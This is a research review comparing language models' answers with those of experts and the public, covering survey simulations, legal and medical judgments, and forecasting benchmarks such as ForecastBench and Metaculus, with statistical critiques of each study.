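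Other links exist in the survey but were too strong in the models' answers. Specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason in the full survey, but 69 points more likely in the models' answers. Shi and Haupt count GPT-5.1's link between philosophy of religion and theism as correct because 78% of specialists in that field are theists. But the model's correlation was 0.88, which would require theism to be rare among other philosophers, and about 17% of them are theists in the survey.

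Temperature 0 may explain part of this exaggeration. If a specialty raised support for a view from 45% to 55%, a model that always gave its best guess would answer "reject" for everyone outside the specialty and "accept" for everyone in it. But temperature 0 can't explain a link that is absent from the full survey, such as the one for philosophers of biology. The sample has fewer than five specialists for each of the suspect links, which is too few to settle that case.

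Shi and Haupt also report that disagreement among the models fell along fewer dimensions than disagreement among the philosophers. Six components accounted for 28% to 34% of the variation in the models' answers and 22% of the variation in the philosophers'. This evidence is weaker because it depends on how the answers to each pair of questions correlate. If the philosophers' decisions to answer each question had been independent, only about ten of the 277 would have answered any given pair. Correlations based on so few people are mostly noise, which spreads variation over more components.

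The models' errors were largest on immortality and arguments for theism, and smallest on whether other people have minds. These differences partly reflect how much the philosophers disagreed with each other on each topic. On arguments for theism, the models' typical error was 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the philosophers' average answer for every philosopher would still have given a typical error of 0.41.

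### Did more training help?

Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 answers that 226 philosophers gave in an earlier PhilPapers survey. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. The preferred answer was the philosopher's own, and the other was its opposite.

The overall pattern of strong and weak correlations between questions came closer to the philosophers' pattern, with a measure of mismatch falling by 60%, but the match for specific pairs of questions barely improved. The answers also became less varied. Their entropy fell by 8.6%, and on 15 questions the model now assigned every philosopher the same answer.

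The researchers suggest several explanations, including too little training data and a method that favors one "correct" position. Sampling at temperature 0 is another possible explanation, because it could hide an improvement in the model's estimate of how philosophers split. The experiment covers only one small model, so it doesn't show that training must reduce variety to increase coherence.

### Similar averages, different distributions

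*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used language models to simulate 535 people who had taken a survey on scientific realism, the view that science describes the world as it really is. The 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The prompts described each physicist only by field, years of experience and kind of research, and each philosopher by the position they had chosen in the debate.

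The main run used GPT-3.5-turbo, which came out before the survey, so its training data could not have included the results. Its mean rating of a statement differed from the humans' by an average of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano came equally close for the physicists. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the simulated population's views closely resemble the real one's.

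That is fair for the averages, but the humans' ratings varied more than the model's, with standard deviations larger by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. Human ratings were often spread evenly over the scale or clustered at one end, whereas the model's usually formed a bell shape around a moderate value. The model also understated the difference between the two professions. Physicists leaned more toward realism than philosophers did, by 4.3 points in the survey and 2.3 in the simulation.

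These are errors in a simulated population, even though the averages are close. A researcher relying on the simulation would learn roughly what physicists think of a statement on average, but could miss that many strongly accept it and many others strongly reject it.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found the model's views more coherent than the humans', and say one might provocatively call machines the better philosophers. They reversed the ratings of statements that oppose realism, then gave respondents higher coherence scores the less their ratings varied. Someone who answered 50 to every statement would therefore get a perfect score. At least some of the model's extra coherence may come from avoiding extreme ratings.

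### When different models did not converge

The main exception comes from computer security. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six professionals who monitor organizations for cyberattacks. Six models then each answered ten times as each professional. The researchers combined the ten runs and found that agreement between different models was uniformly low, and no higher than the models' agreement with the professionals.

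The study differs from the economics one in several ways that could explain this. Its models were older, and two were very small. They ran at their default temperatures, so the same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. There is also published research on the economists' propositions, whereas much of this survey was about the respondent's own workplace, such as how it used AI. The models couldn't infer that from a job title and an industry, so they had to guess, and their guesses differed. Low agreement of this kind doesn't show that the models captured the experts' real disagreements.

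The models looked much more alike when Giarimpampa and colleagues asked for whole distributions. Each model simulated the 20 practitioners in an earlier study, with instructions to represent diverse viewpoints. The distributions were similar across models and hardly changed from run to run. They also resembled the human distribution in overall shape, but most of them gave too much weight to rarely chosen options and so scored badly on a measure that heavily penalizes errors on those options.

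Giving rare options too much weight would usually make a distribution too wide, not too narrow. This seems to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that the models showed reduced variance and a pull toward the middle. They based this conclusion partly on reading the answers, in which models given different personas tended to fall back on moderate, generic best practice. The study had only six human experts for comparison, too few to establish how large the effect is.

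The researchers also asked the models to reproduce annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. The models' distributions changed little from year to year, although the practitioners' answers did change. The distributions were no closer to surveys published before the models' training cutoffs than to later ones, so they don't seem to come from memorized percentages.

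## Do models lean toward lay opinion where the public and experts differ?

Models' training data gives reasons to expect either answer. It includes huge amounts of ordinary people's writing, such as comment sections and social media, and Arbel (2025) argues in *The Generative Reasonable Person* that this gives models good access to how lay people reason. But Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that mainstream science dominates the internet on technical subjects, so models' answers on those subjects should usually reflect it.

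Testing whether models lean toward lay opinion requires putting the same question to a model, experts and the public, and the experts and the public have to differ. Gürdal and Torul's models gave the economists' most common answer 58% of the time, but without the public's answers we can't tell whether the models' other answers leaned toward the public's. The matches don't show which group the models follow either, on questions where the public agrees with economists.

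### Placing a model between two groups

A simple index then shows where the model falls:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{public}}{\text{expert} - \text{public}}$$

Suppose 40% of the public and 90% of experts agree with a claim, and a model agrees with it in 75% of repeated runs. The index is (75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.7, so the model is 70% of the way from the public to the experts. The model matches the public at 0 and the experts at 1. A negative index means the model is even further from the experts than the public is.

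A model that gives the same reply every time can't score between the public and experts. In this example, it would score 1.2 if it always agreed and −0.8 if it never did. Researchers therefore need repeated runs that vary, or an average over many questions.

Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, compared economists' opinions with the public's. They used 19 propositions that had been put to what is now the Clark Center's US panel, which then had 41 members, and asked representative samples of about 1,000 American households about simplified versions. The share agreeing differed between the two groups by 35 percentage points on average. The table shows six of the propositions.

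| Proposition, in short | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing | Economists uncertain or without an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 22.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 75.7% | 11.4% | 31.4% |
| The NAFTA trade agreement made Americans better off on average | 46.2% | 94.6% | 5.4% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 45.6% | 91.7% | 2.8% |
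| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus will exceed its costs | 43.4% | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| School vouchers would make most students better off | 56.3% | 51.4% | 42.9% |

The gap between the public and economists tended to be larger on questions where fewer economists were uncertain, though the link was significant only at the 10% level. People's not knowing the experts' view doesn't seem to explain the gap. When interviewers told people that nearly all economic experts preferred a carbon tax before asking for their opinion, support rose only from 23% to 26%. When people were told the experts' view on the other questions, support for NAFTA rose from 46% to 51%, and the belief that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%.

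Sapienza and Zingales think people distrust assumptions that economists take for granted, such as that the government would return the revenue from a carbon tax. They asked people who preferred car standards whether they would switch to a carbon tax if the government promised to offset it by cutting other taxes. Only 17% said yes, and about half of those who refused said they didn't trust the government to do it.

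Economists may also read the questions more literally than the public does. They answered the two stimulus questions very differently, while the public gave nearly the same answer to both, perhaps because people thought both asked whether the stimulus was worthwhile. A model that interprets questions literally could therefore give answers similar to the economists' even if it lacks their knowledge of the subject.

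The public and the economists saw different wording, which could also affect a model's answers. According to Sapienza and Zingales's online appendix, the public judged a plan to spend the government's education money on vouchers, while the economists judged a plan to let public school students use their share of the money at any public or private school. A fair comparison of the model with both groups would give it both versions.

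### When the index misleads

The index is more sensitive to a model's answers when the public and experts nearly agree. On the voucher question, a model that agreed 50% of the time would score 1.3, and one that agreed 60% of the time would score −0.8. On the carbon tax, the same 10-point difference would change the index by only 0.14.

Even the near-agreement on vouchers is partly an artefact of the scoring. Only about 6% of the economists disagreed with the claim, compared with about 35% of the public. The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, a later comparison modelled on this one, counts only people who take a side. On that measure, 90% of the economists and 62% of the public agreed with the claim. The gap grows from 5 points, with the public agreeing more, to 28 points, with the economists agreeing more. A model that always took a side and agreed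 75% of the time would score −3.8 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.

A score between 0 and 1 also doesn't have to mean a compromise between lay and expert opinion. A model that answered at random would agree with each claim half the time, and would score about 0.4 on both the carbon tax and "Buy American". The raw agreement rates would show this, because they would be the same for a claim that economists accept and one that they reject.

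### Lay people, lawyers and a hidden fee

Arbel's study includes an experiment that covers models, lay people and legal professionals. In the scenario, a company promises a customer, both orally and in a flyer, that there will be no fee. The customer then discovers a $2.99 charge on each payment, which the fine print allows. Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers had earlier asked lay people and legal professionals to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the customer had consented, how fair the fee was and how likely a court was to enforce it. Lay people gave higher ratings than the professionals for consent and the likelihood of enforcement.

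Arbel put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each simulated respondent had a detailed persona from a nationally representative pool, including age, education, income and politics. Arbel averaged each model's three ratings and measured how far these averages were from each human group's.

Five of the eight models were closer to the lay people, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium were closer to the professionals. If each model had been equally likely to be closer to either group, five or more would have been closer to the lay people 36% of the time. Arbel reports this figure but still concludes that models with personas "speak in lay registers". A five-to-three split is not enough evidence for that conclusion.

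The models' position relative to the two human groups also varied across the three ratings. Their average was close to the lay average on enforcement and about midway between the groups on consent. On fairness, it was significantly below the lay average and nearer to the professionals', but this is weak evidence of a lean toward the professionals because the two human groups did not differ significantly on that rating. All eight models rated enforcement highest and fairness lowest, as did both human groups, so the ranking does not show a lean toward either group.

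The paper does not make clear who the professionals were. The main text describes them as being from Harvard and Yale law schools, while a footnote mentions 92 clerks working in California courts.

Arbel instructed the models to simulate an ordinary person's knowledge, values and beliefs, so the ratings may not be the models' own. When Arbel also ran the experiment without personas, the models' ratings were roughly 0.3 points further from the lay averages on each question.

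The persona made a larger difference in an experiment on negligence, which replicated work by Christopher Jaeger. In Jaeger's study, lay people judged someone who failed to take a precaution before an accident. On a 21-point scale, they were about 5.0 points harsher if most people took the precaution than if few did. Their judgments differed by only 1.1 points depending on whether the precaution was worth its cost, and that difference could have been due to chance. Legal textbooks give costs and benefits much more weight.

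| | Effect of common practice | Effect of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Models with personas | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Models without personas | 8.5 | 6.8 |

With and without personas, the models gave more weight to common practice than to cost, as lay people did. But the two effects were much closer in size without personas, which suggests that the models' default answers draw more on textbook doctrine. No lawyers took part in this experiment, so it can't show how close the models came to professional judgement.

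A third experiment, on consent, gave mixed results. Sommers had found that people see more consent when a shop lies about whether a purchase earns reward points than when it lies about what the product is, even if the buyer cares only about the points. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern, which is contrary to legal doctrine. But when the lie was about points, lay people rated consent at 4.7 out of 7, while models with personas rated it at 2.4. The models' lower rating is closer to the standard legal view that such a lie invalidates consent. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models reluctant to say that a deceived person consented.

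### Models that trust research claims more than the public does

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) directly compared 192 lay people, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two chatbots that were given no personas. They all read 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Some were generics, sweeping statements without "some" or "many", such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Participants rated each finding from 1 to 5 on how widely it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to follow it up or use it (termed "impact").

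The table shows how much each group's ratings of the generic statements differed from lay people's, after adjusting for factors such as whether the raters were native English speakers.

| | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

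Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more cautious than lay people, while both models were less cautious. The biomedical researchers' impact rating is the only figure in the table that isn't statistically significant. Measured against psychologists, ChatGPT-5's index is −0.8 for breadth and −4.8 for credibility. The credibility figure is far from zero mainly because lay people and psychologists were only 0.22 points apart, so its sign is more informative than its size.

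ChatGPT-5 rated generic claims 0.6 points broader than psychologists did, and past-tense claims 1.3 points broader. A past-tense claim such as "Statins reduced the risk" sounds more like a report about the patients in one study, and psychologists rated such claims as much narrower than generic ones.

These results don't show that the models were wrong. Peters and colleagues had no independent measure of how well supported each finding was, and some of the findings, including the one about statins, rest on far more than one study. A model that recognized those findings could reasonably rate them as more credible than a psychologist would. But this explains less easily why the models reacted less to wording that limits a claim.

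Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among the humans, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its replies, often because it sounded confident and was easy to understand. DeepSeek chose "suggests" in 56% of its replies, close to the human rate, although it had rated the findings as the most widely applicable.

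### Models that side with professionals

In mental health, the main evidence suggests that models lean toward expert opinion instead. Elyoseph and Levkovich (2024), in *Comparing the Perspectives of Generative AI, Mental Health Experts*, described a young person with schizophrenia to four chatbots in August 2023, 20 times each, and asked for the most likely outcome. They compared the replies with Australian surveys of professionals and 982 members of the public. In those surveys, 30% of the public expected a full recovery with no further problems if the person was treated, compared with 2% of psychiatrists and 9% of nurses.

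ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude gave significantly more pessimistic answers than the public, but their answers did not differ significantly from those of any of the four professional groups. If the six possible outcomes are numbered from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), the public averaged 2.1 and the psychiatrists 2.9. The three models averaged 2.65 to 2.75, an index of 0.7 to 0.9. ChatGPT-3.5's answers were much more pessimistic than the psychiatrists', with an average of 3.5 and an index of 1.9.

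The averages don't show how much the answers differed, though. ChatGPT-4 predicted a partial recovery, with no mention of recurring problems, in 75% of its replies, but only 6% of psychiatrists chose that option. Most psychiatrists chose a full or partial recovery in which problems would probably recur. ChatGPT-4's answers were slightly further from the psychiatrists' (total variation distance 0.69) than from the public's (0.65). This measure ignores the order of the outcomes, and 20 runs of one model will cluster more than hundreds of people do. Still, ChatGPT-4 matched professionals in its general level of pessimism but not in its specific forecast.

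News reliability is the other topic with data on all three groups. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models judge 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from their homepages. The models agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable, but two of them disagreed with it on about a third of the sites it considers reliable.

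Loru and colleagues then had 50 lay people and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure on Italian sites, with 27 sites in the comparison. The lay people's verdicts were not clearly related to NewsGuard's. Gemini rejected every unreliable site, but this is weak evidence of expertise because it rejected so many other sites too. It also rejected 77% of the sites that the lay people trusted.

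The models' criteria were closer to professional practice than lay people's were. Gemini usually ranked transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, as fact-checkers might, while lay people often put it last. But the sites' reputations may have influenced the verdicts as much as any criterion. In the English-language test, a Gemini model did nearly as well when it was given only a site's web address, scoring 0.78, compared with 0.86 otherwise, on a measure where 1 is perfect. It must have relied largely on prior information about the sites, which could include NewsGuard's own ratings.

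### Household inflation without an expert group

A Bank of England study found that a model can resemble the public in one respect and official statistics in another. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026), in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the Bank's survey of households' views on inflation. They chose this old model because its training data end in September 2021, before UK inflation surged, so it could not have recalled the surge or the survey results. When asked without any price information, GPT models reported inflation about 3 percentage points higher for each year later they were released.

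The prompts told the model to pretend to be a person of a given age, region, income and so on, and gave it recent price rises. One example in a 2025 version of the paper by Anesti and colleagues lists rises of 17% for food, 9.8% for restaurants and cafes, and about 88% for energy. The model then chose a range for overall inflation from a list.

The model's answers tracked both the survey results and official figures at short horizons, and reproduced differences between households by income, housing tenure and social class. Like people's answers, they responded strongly to food prices, although food made up only about 10% of the price index. But when Anesti and colleagues compared demographic groups, the model's answers were often closer to the official figures than the households' were.

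Some of the resemblance comes from the study's design, because the researchers had tuned the model's randomness on an earlier wave of the survey and the personas prompted it to give household views. The match was weak at the level of individuals. The model also reacted inconsistently to changes in the figures, so Anesti and colleagues doubt that it had a coherent concept of inflation.

The index can't be calculated because the study had no expert group, such as professional forecasters. Official statistics can't replace expert opinion because they record what happened, not what experts believed at the time. An answer near the official figure could still have been far from the experts' view.

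### Fringe science by instruction

Collins and colleagues set out to steer models away from expert judgement, so their study doesn't show models drifting from it on their own. They coined the word "malignment" for using the methods that align a model with acceptable values to promote controversial claims instead. To demonstrate it, they built two custom versions of ChatGPT, one on gravitational waves and one on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts alternative theories, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work.

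Two physicists scored the answers for correctness out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, standard ChatGPT 5.1 averaged 7.9 and the fringe version averaged 1.4. The fringe version said, for example, that the waves were real but were not ripples in spacetime. The answers were fluent, and the non-physicists on the team could not have told which were wrong.

The study is good evidence that anyone can cheaply build a chatbot that presents fringe physics as fact. It is not evidence of drift, because the fringe versions were following their instructions and the unmodified model largely agreed with the experts. It also has no bearing on lay opinion, because it had no public group and the people who post on viXra are usually qualified scientists. Collins and colleagues suggest that a shift in what people write online could change models' answers without anyone intervening, but they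 did not test this.

They did find a different weakness when they asked several unmodified models to write up a supposed detection of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none noticed that the LIGO detector could not have picked up such a system. Most lay people would also miss both problems, but the models' failure shows a lack of specialist knowledge rather than a preference for what the public believes.

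### Subjects without a direct test

Published tests that compare language models with both experts and the public seem to be rare or missing for the subjects where the gap between the two groups is best known, including economics, nuclear power and genetically modified food. The same seems true of AI risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares academic AI experts with the general public but does not include language models. It is therefore unclear whether a chatbot with no persona leans toward the public on these subjects.

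This would be easiest to test in economics, where the public and the economists were at least 30 points apart on 13 of Sapienza and Zingales's 19 propositions. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models both whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would, and researchers could do the same here. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time, which is unsurprising for common sense. On the carbon tax, however, a model that agreed with the economists and correctly predicted the public's view should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. If it answered no to both, it would be agreeing with the public. Recall would still be a problem, since a model could score close to 1 by repeating the economists' published votes.

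## How do models and expert forecasters compare once outcomes are known?

Once events settle a forecasting question, researchers can measure how close the model was to the experts and, separately, how close each was to the outcome. The table shows four invented forecasts with their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Event | Experts | Model | Happened? | Experts' Brier | Model's Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
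| A recession starts next year | 10% | 12% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The central bank cuts rates by June | 85% | 90% | No | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| The government wins the election | 70% | 25% | No | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| The strike ends by Friday | 80% | 30% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The model was wrong about the rate cut, though its forecast was close to the experts', and right about the election, where it differed from them by 45 points. If a study measured only closeness to the experts, the rate cut would count in the model's favor and the election against it. One miss doesn't show that 85% was a bad forecast, since events with that probability fail to happen 15% of the time. Real comparisons therefore average over many questions.

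Closeness does limit how much the scores can differ. If the model states $m$, the experts state $e$ and the outcome is $o$ (0 or 1), then

$$(m-o)^2 - (e-o)^2 = (m-e)(m+e-2o)$$

The last factor is always between −2 and 2, so a model within 5 points of the experts can score at most 0.10 better or worse than they do. A model that copies the experts will be about as accurate as they are. This matters because several of the main studies gave models human forecasts to work from.

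### Simulating the US survey

Each quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks about 40 professional forecasters to predict GDP, unemployment, inflation and other figures. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, had GPT-4o mini answer the survey for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. They wrote a persona for each panelist from public information such as education, employer and job title. They also gave the model the economic data available at the time and the real panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter, and instructed it to ignore any later information.

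The researchers compared the median simulated forecast with the median human forecast. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the simulated panel had the lower average error on 17 of 22 variables, though the difference was often small. For unemployment, its error was 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.94 for the humans. For the three-month Treasury bill rate, it was 1.15, compared with 1.21. Results for the current quarter were mixed.

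Some of the data look wrong. Both panels missed the current quarter's GDP price index by about 22 points on average, though the index averaged only 92. The cause is probably a mismatch of base years, and it makes the simulated panel's apparent win in 98% of quarters meaningless. The data also include a quarter with core consumer inflation of −28%, which never happened. The figures for unemployment and interest rates are more believable than the overall count of 17.

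A more serious worry is that the model had seen the outcomes in training. Hansen and colleagues tested this by asking it to recall the actual values instead of forecasting them. Its average error on the recalled values was about 17 times as large as on its current-quarter forecasts, and they concluded that recall could not explain the accuracy of its forecasts.

But that average covers large differences between variables. The model was very poor at recalling figures such as GDP in billions of dollars, but quite good at recalling rates. Its recall error works out at about 0.32 points for unemployment and 0.26 for the ten-year Treasury yield, about a third of its error when forecasting the same variables four quarters ahead. It therefore had a far better idea of later unemployment rates than any forecaster could have had at the time. It can't have used much of this knowledge, or its forecasts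 would have been much better, but a little would be enough to produce a lead of 0.03 points.

The interest rate forecasts fit this explanation too. While US rates were near zero, the human panel kept predicting that they would rise within a year. The simulated panel expected them to stay near zero until the Federal Reserve began raising them in 2015. A forecaster who half remembered the outcome would make these predictions, but so would one who expected rates to stay where they were.

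Hansen and colleagues also ran the simulation for 2024, after the model's training data ended. One quarter ahead, the simulated panel had the lower error on 7 of the 22 variables, compared with 16 in the earlier period. Four quarters are too few to establish a reversal, particularly as many of the variables move together, but one would expect this drop if recalling outcomes from the training data had helped the model in the earlier period. In the current-quarter forecasts for 2024, the simulated panel's average error was 0.00 for eight variables, including consumer spending and net exports. Nobody forecasts net exports that accurately, so the prompt probably contained the published figures.

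The study also tested which parts of the prompt mattered, by removing them one after another:

| Removed from the prompt | Error, current quarter | Error, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | 1.14 times | 1.06 times |
| Personas and current data | 1.31 times | 1.06 times |
| Personas, current data and past human forecasts | 8.88 times | 2.52 times |

Hansen and colleagues conclude that past human forecasts contribute most to the model's accuracy because they contain insights that the data lack. They may be right, but they never removed the past forecasts alone. They had already removed the current data, so removing the forecasts left the model without any recent figure for the size of the economy. For unemployment, where a sensible guess needs less information, removing everything raised the error by only 10% to 12%. Most of the persona effects were not statistically significant.

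### Simulating the European survey

Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, did the same for the European Central Bank's survey, on a much larger scale. GPT-4o answered 50 quarterly rounds from 2013 to 2025 as each of 2,368 economics-related personas selected from a public collection. The prompts included the bank's latest press release and recent economic data. Six of the rounds came after the model's training cutoff.

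The table shows some of the results in percentage points. "Error" is the average miss of the panel's median forecast in the 2013–2023 rounds, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the forecasts within a typical round.

| | Model's error | Human error | Model's spread | Human spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.243 |
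| GDP growth, current year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| GDP growth, two years ahead | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.262 |
| Unemployment, current year | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.194 |

The model and expert panels were about equally accurate. Their errors were identical in 7 of 16 comparisons, and neither side led consistently. This broadly held after the training cutoff, when the model did better on current-year unemployment (an error of 0.05 against 0.15) and worse on current-year inflation (0.10 against 0.01). With at most six rounds, those differences could easily be due to chance.

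Iadisernia and Camassa report that the differences in win rates between the two sides are statistically significant, but they seem to have counted thousands of nearly identical personas as separate evidence. If they had compared only the panel medians over six rounds, each side's share of wins would be a multiple of one sixth. The published shares include 28% and 68%, neither of which is.

The personas made no measurable difference to accuracy: leaving them out changed the typical error by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). They also did little to make the forecasts differ from one another. GPT-4o's forecasts varied only about a fifth as much as the humans' did, even though it ran at temperature 1 rather than the temperature of 0 that might have suppressed disagreement in the simulation of philosophers.

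It may seem odd that the panels were equally accurate when one had so much less disagreement, since averaging diverse forecasts usually helps. For $N$ forecasts $f_i$ with average $\bar f$, the gain is exactly their variance:

$$(\bar f - o)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

For next year's inflation, the variance was about 0.06 among the humans' forecasts and 0.002 among the simulated forecasters'. A typical miss was one percentage point, a squared error of 1. The comparison is rough because the study used medians and absolute errors, but it suggests that combining the humans' differing forecasts removed at most around 6% of their squared error, and that nearly all of the error was common to the whole panel.

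The low spread among the simulated forecasters could mislead anyone who takes agreement as a sign of certainty. They typically differed by 0.04 points on next year's inflation and missed it by 0.95. The human forecasters' disagreement was also much smaller than their error, though the difference was less drastic. The European survey also asks its panelists for probabilities, but Iadisernia and Camassa used only the point forecasts, so their study doesn't measure the model's stated confidence.

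### Comparing a median with a mean

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which people and AI systems state their confidence directly, as probabilities for single events such as an election result or a company's share price passing some level. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 334 tournament questions from July to September 2024, providing summaries of news articles from before each question closed. Each model answered every question five times. Metaculus had paid ten forecasters with strong records to answer some of the same questions.

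Lu compares two different statistics in concluding that the experts were far ahead of OpenAI's o3, the best model. The experts' Brier score of 0.0225 is their median over 157 questions. The score for o3, 0.1352, apparently comes from taking the median of its five answers to each question and then averaging the results over all 334 questions. The experts' average was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's.

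A median Brier score can make almost any decent forecaster look excellent. Suppose someone states 85% confidence on ten questions and is right about eight. Each correct forecast scores 0.0225 and each wrong one 0.7225, so the median is 0.0225 and the mean is 0.1625, very close to the experts' median and mean. The median doesn't reflect how badly the forecaster did on the two wrong forecasts, which the Brier score is largely meant to penalize.

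The averages don't show that o3 beat the experts either, because they cover different questions, and the experts' 157 may have been harder or easier than the full set. The gap of 0.022 is also only about one standard error. Lu has a second set of 130 questions that used news articles from the day each question opened, which left less room for later information to leak in. On that set, the experts averaged 0.1222 over 41 questions and o3-pro averaged 0.1303 over all 130, a difference again well within the margin of error. Lu's data are therefore consistent with rough equality, but can't rule out a moderate lead for either side.

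Lu compared models' stated probabilities with actual outcomes and found that most models were overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to a stated probability of about 70%, but events it considered more likely than that happened much less often than it predicted. Lu gives no calibration curve for the experts, so we can't tell whether the models were worse calibrated than the experts.

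### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate in past tournaments. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Half of the score comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

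In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Superforecasters still led on both kinds of question when the institute changed its scoring scale in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

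By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI systems had matched them on dataset questions in May. On market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events, a system from Cassi AI now ranked above them.

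The institute tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters, and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 to 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. A value like 0.14 would not be surprising if a system were slightly less accurate, so "indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal".

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The AI systems have been given new questions since then, and the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on them. The institute acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out that most of the questions resolved so far are short-term.

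A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results argued that comparing one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters was unfair to the model. The variance formula supports this objection, since a crowd gains from disagreement among its members and a single forecast can't. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

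*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions with the market price they were given with each question. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026, 442 scored worse than that price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A version of Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A good score on these questions may therefore show how well a system used the judgement of human traders. That is a useful skill, but it doesn't establish that the system could have done as well alone.

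### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus provides a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

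| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons. By summer 2026, when ten professionals faced a team of the ten best bots, it had almost disappeared (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could plausibly have been up to about 6 points in either direction, which is smaller than any gap in 2024 or 2025.

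A bot team's score depends heavily on which bots are included. A team of all 274 scored −12.1. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked individual people and bots together, but they went from holding nine of the top ten places in spring to six in summer.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate tournament, the Metaculus Cup, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

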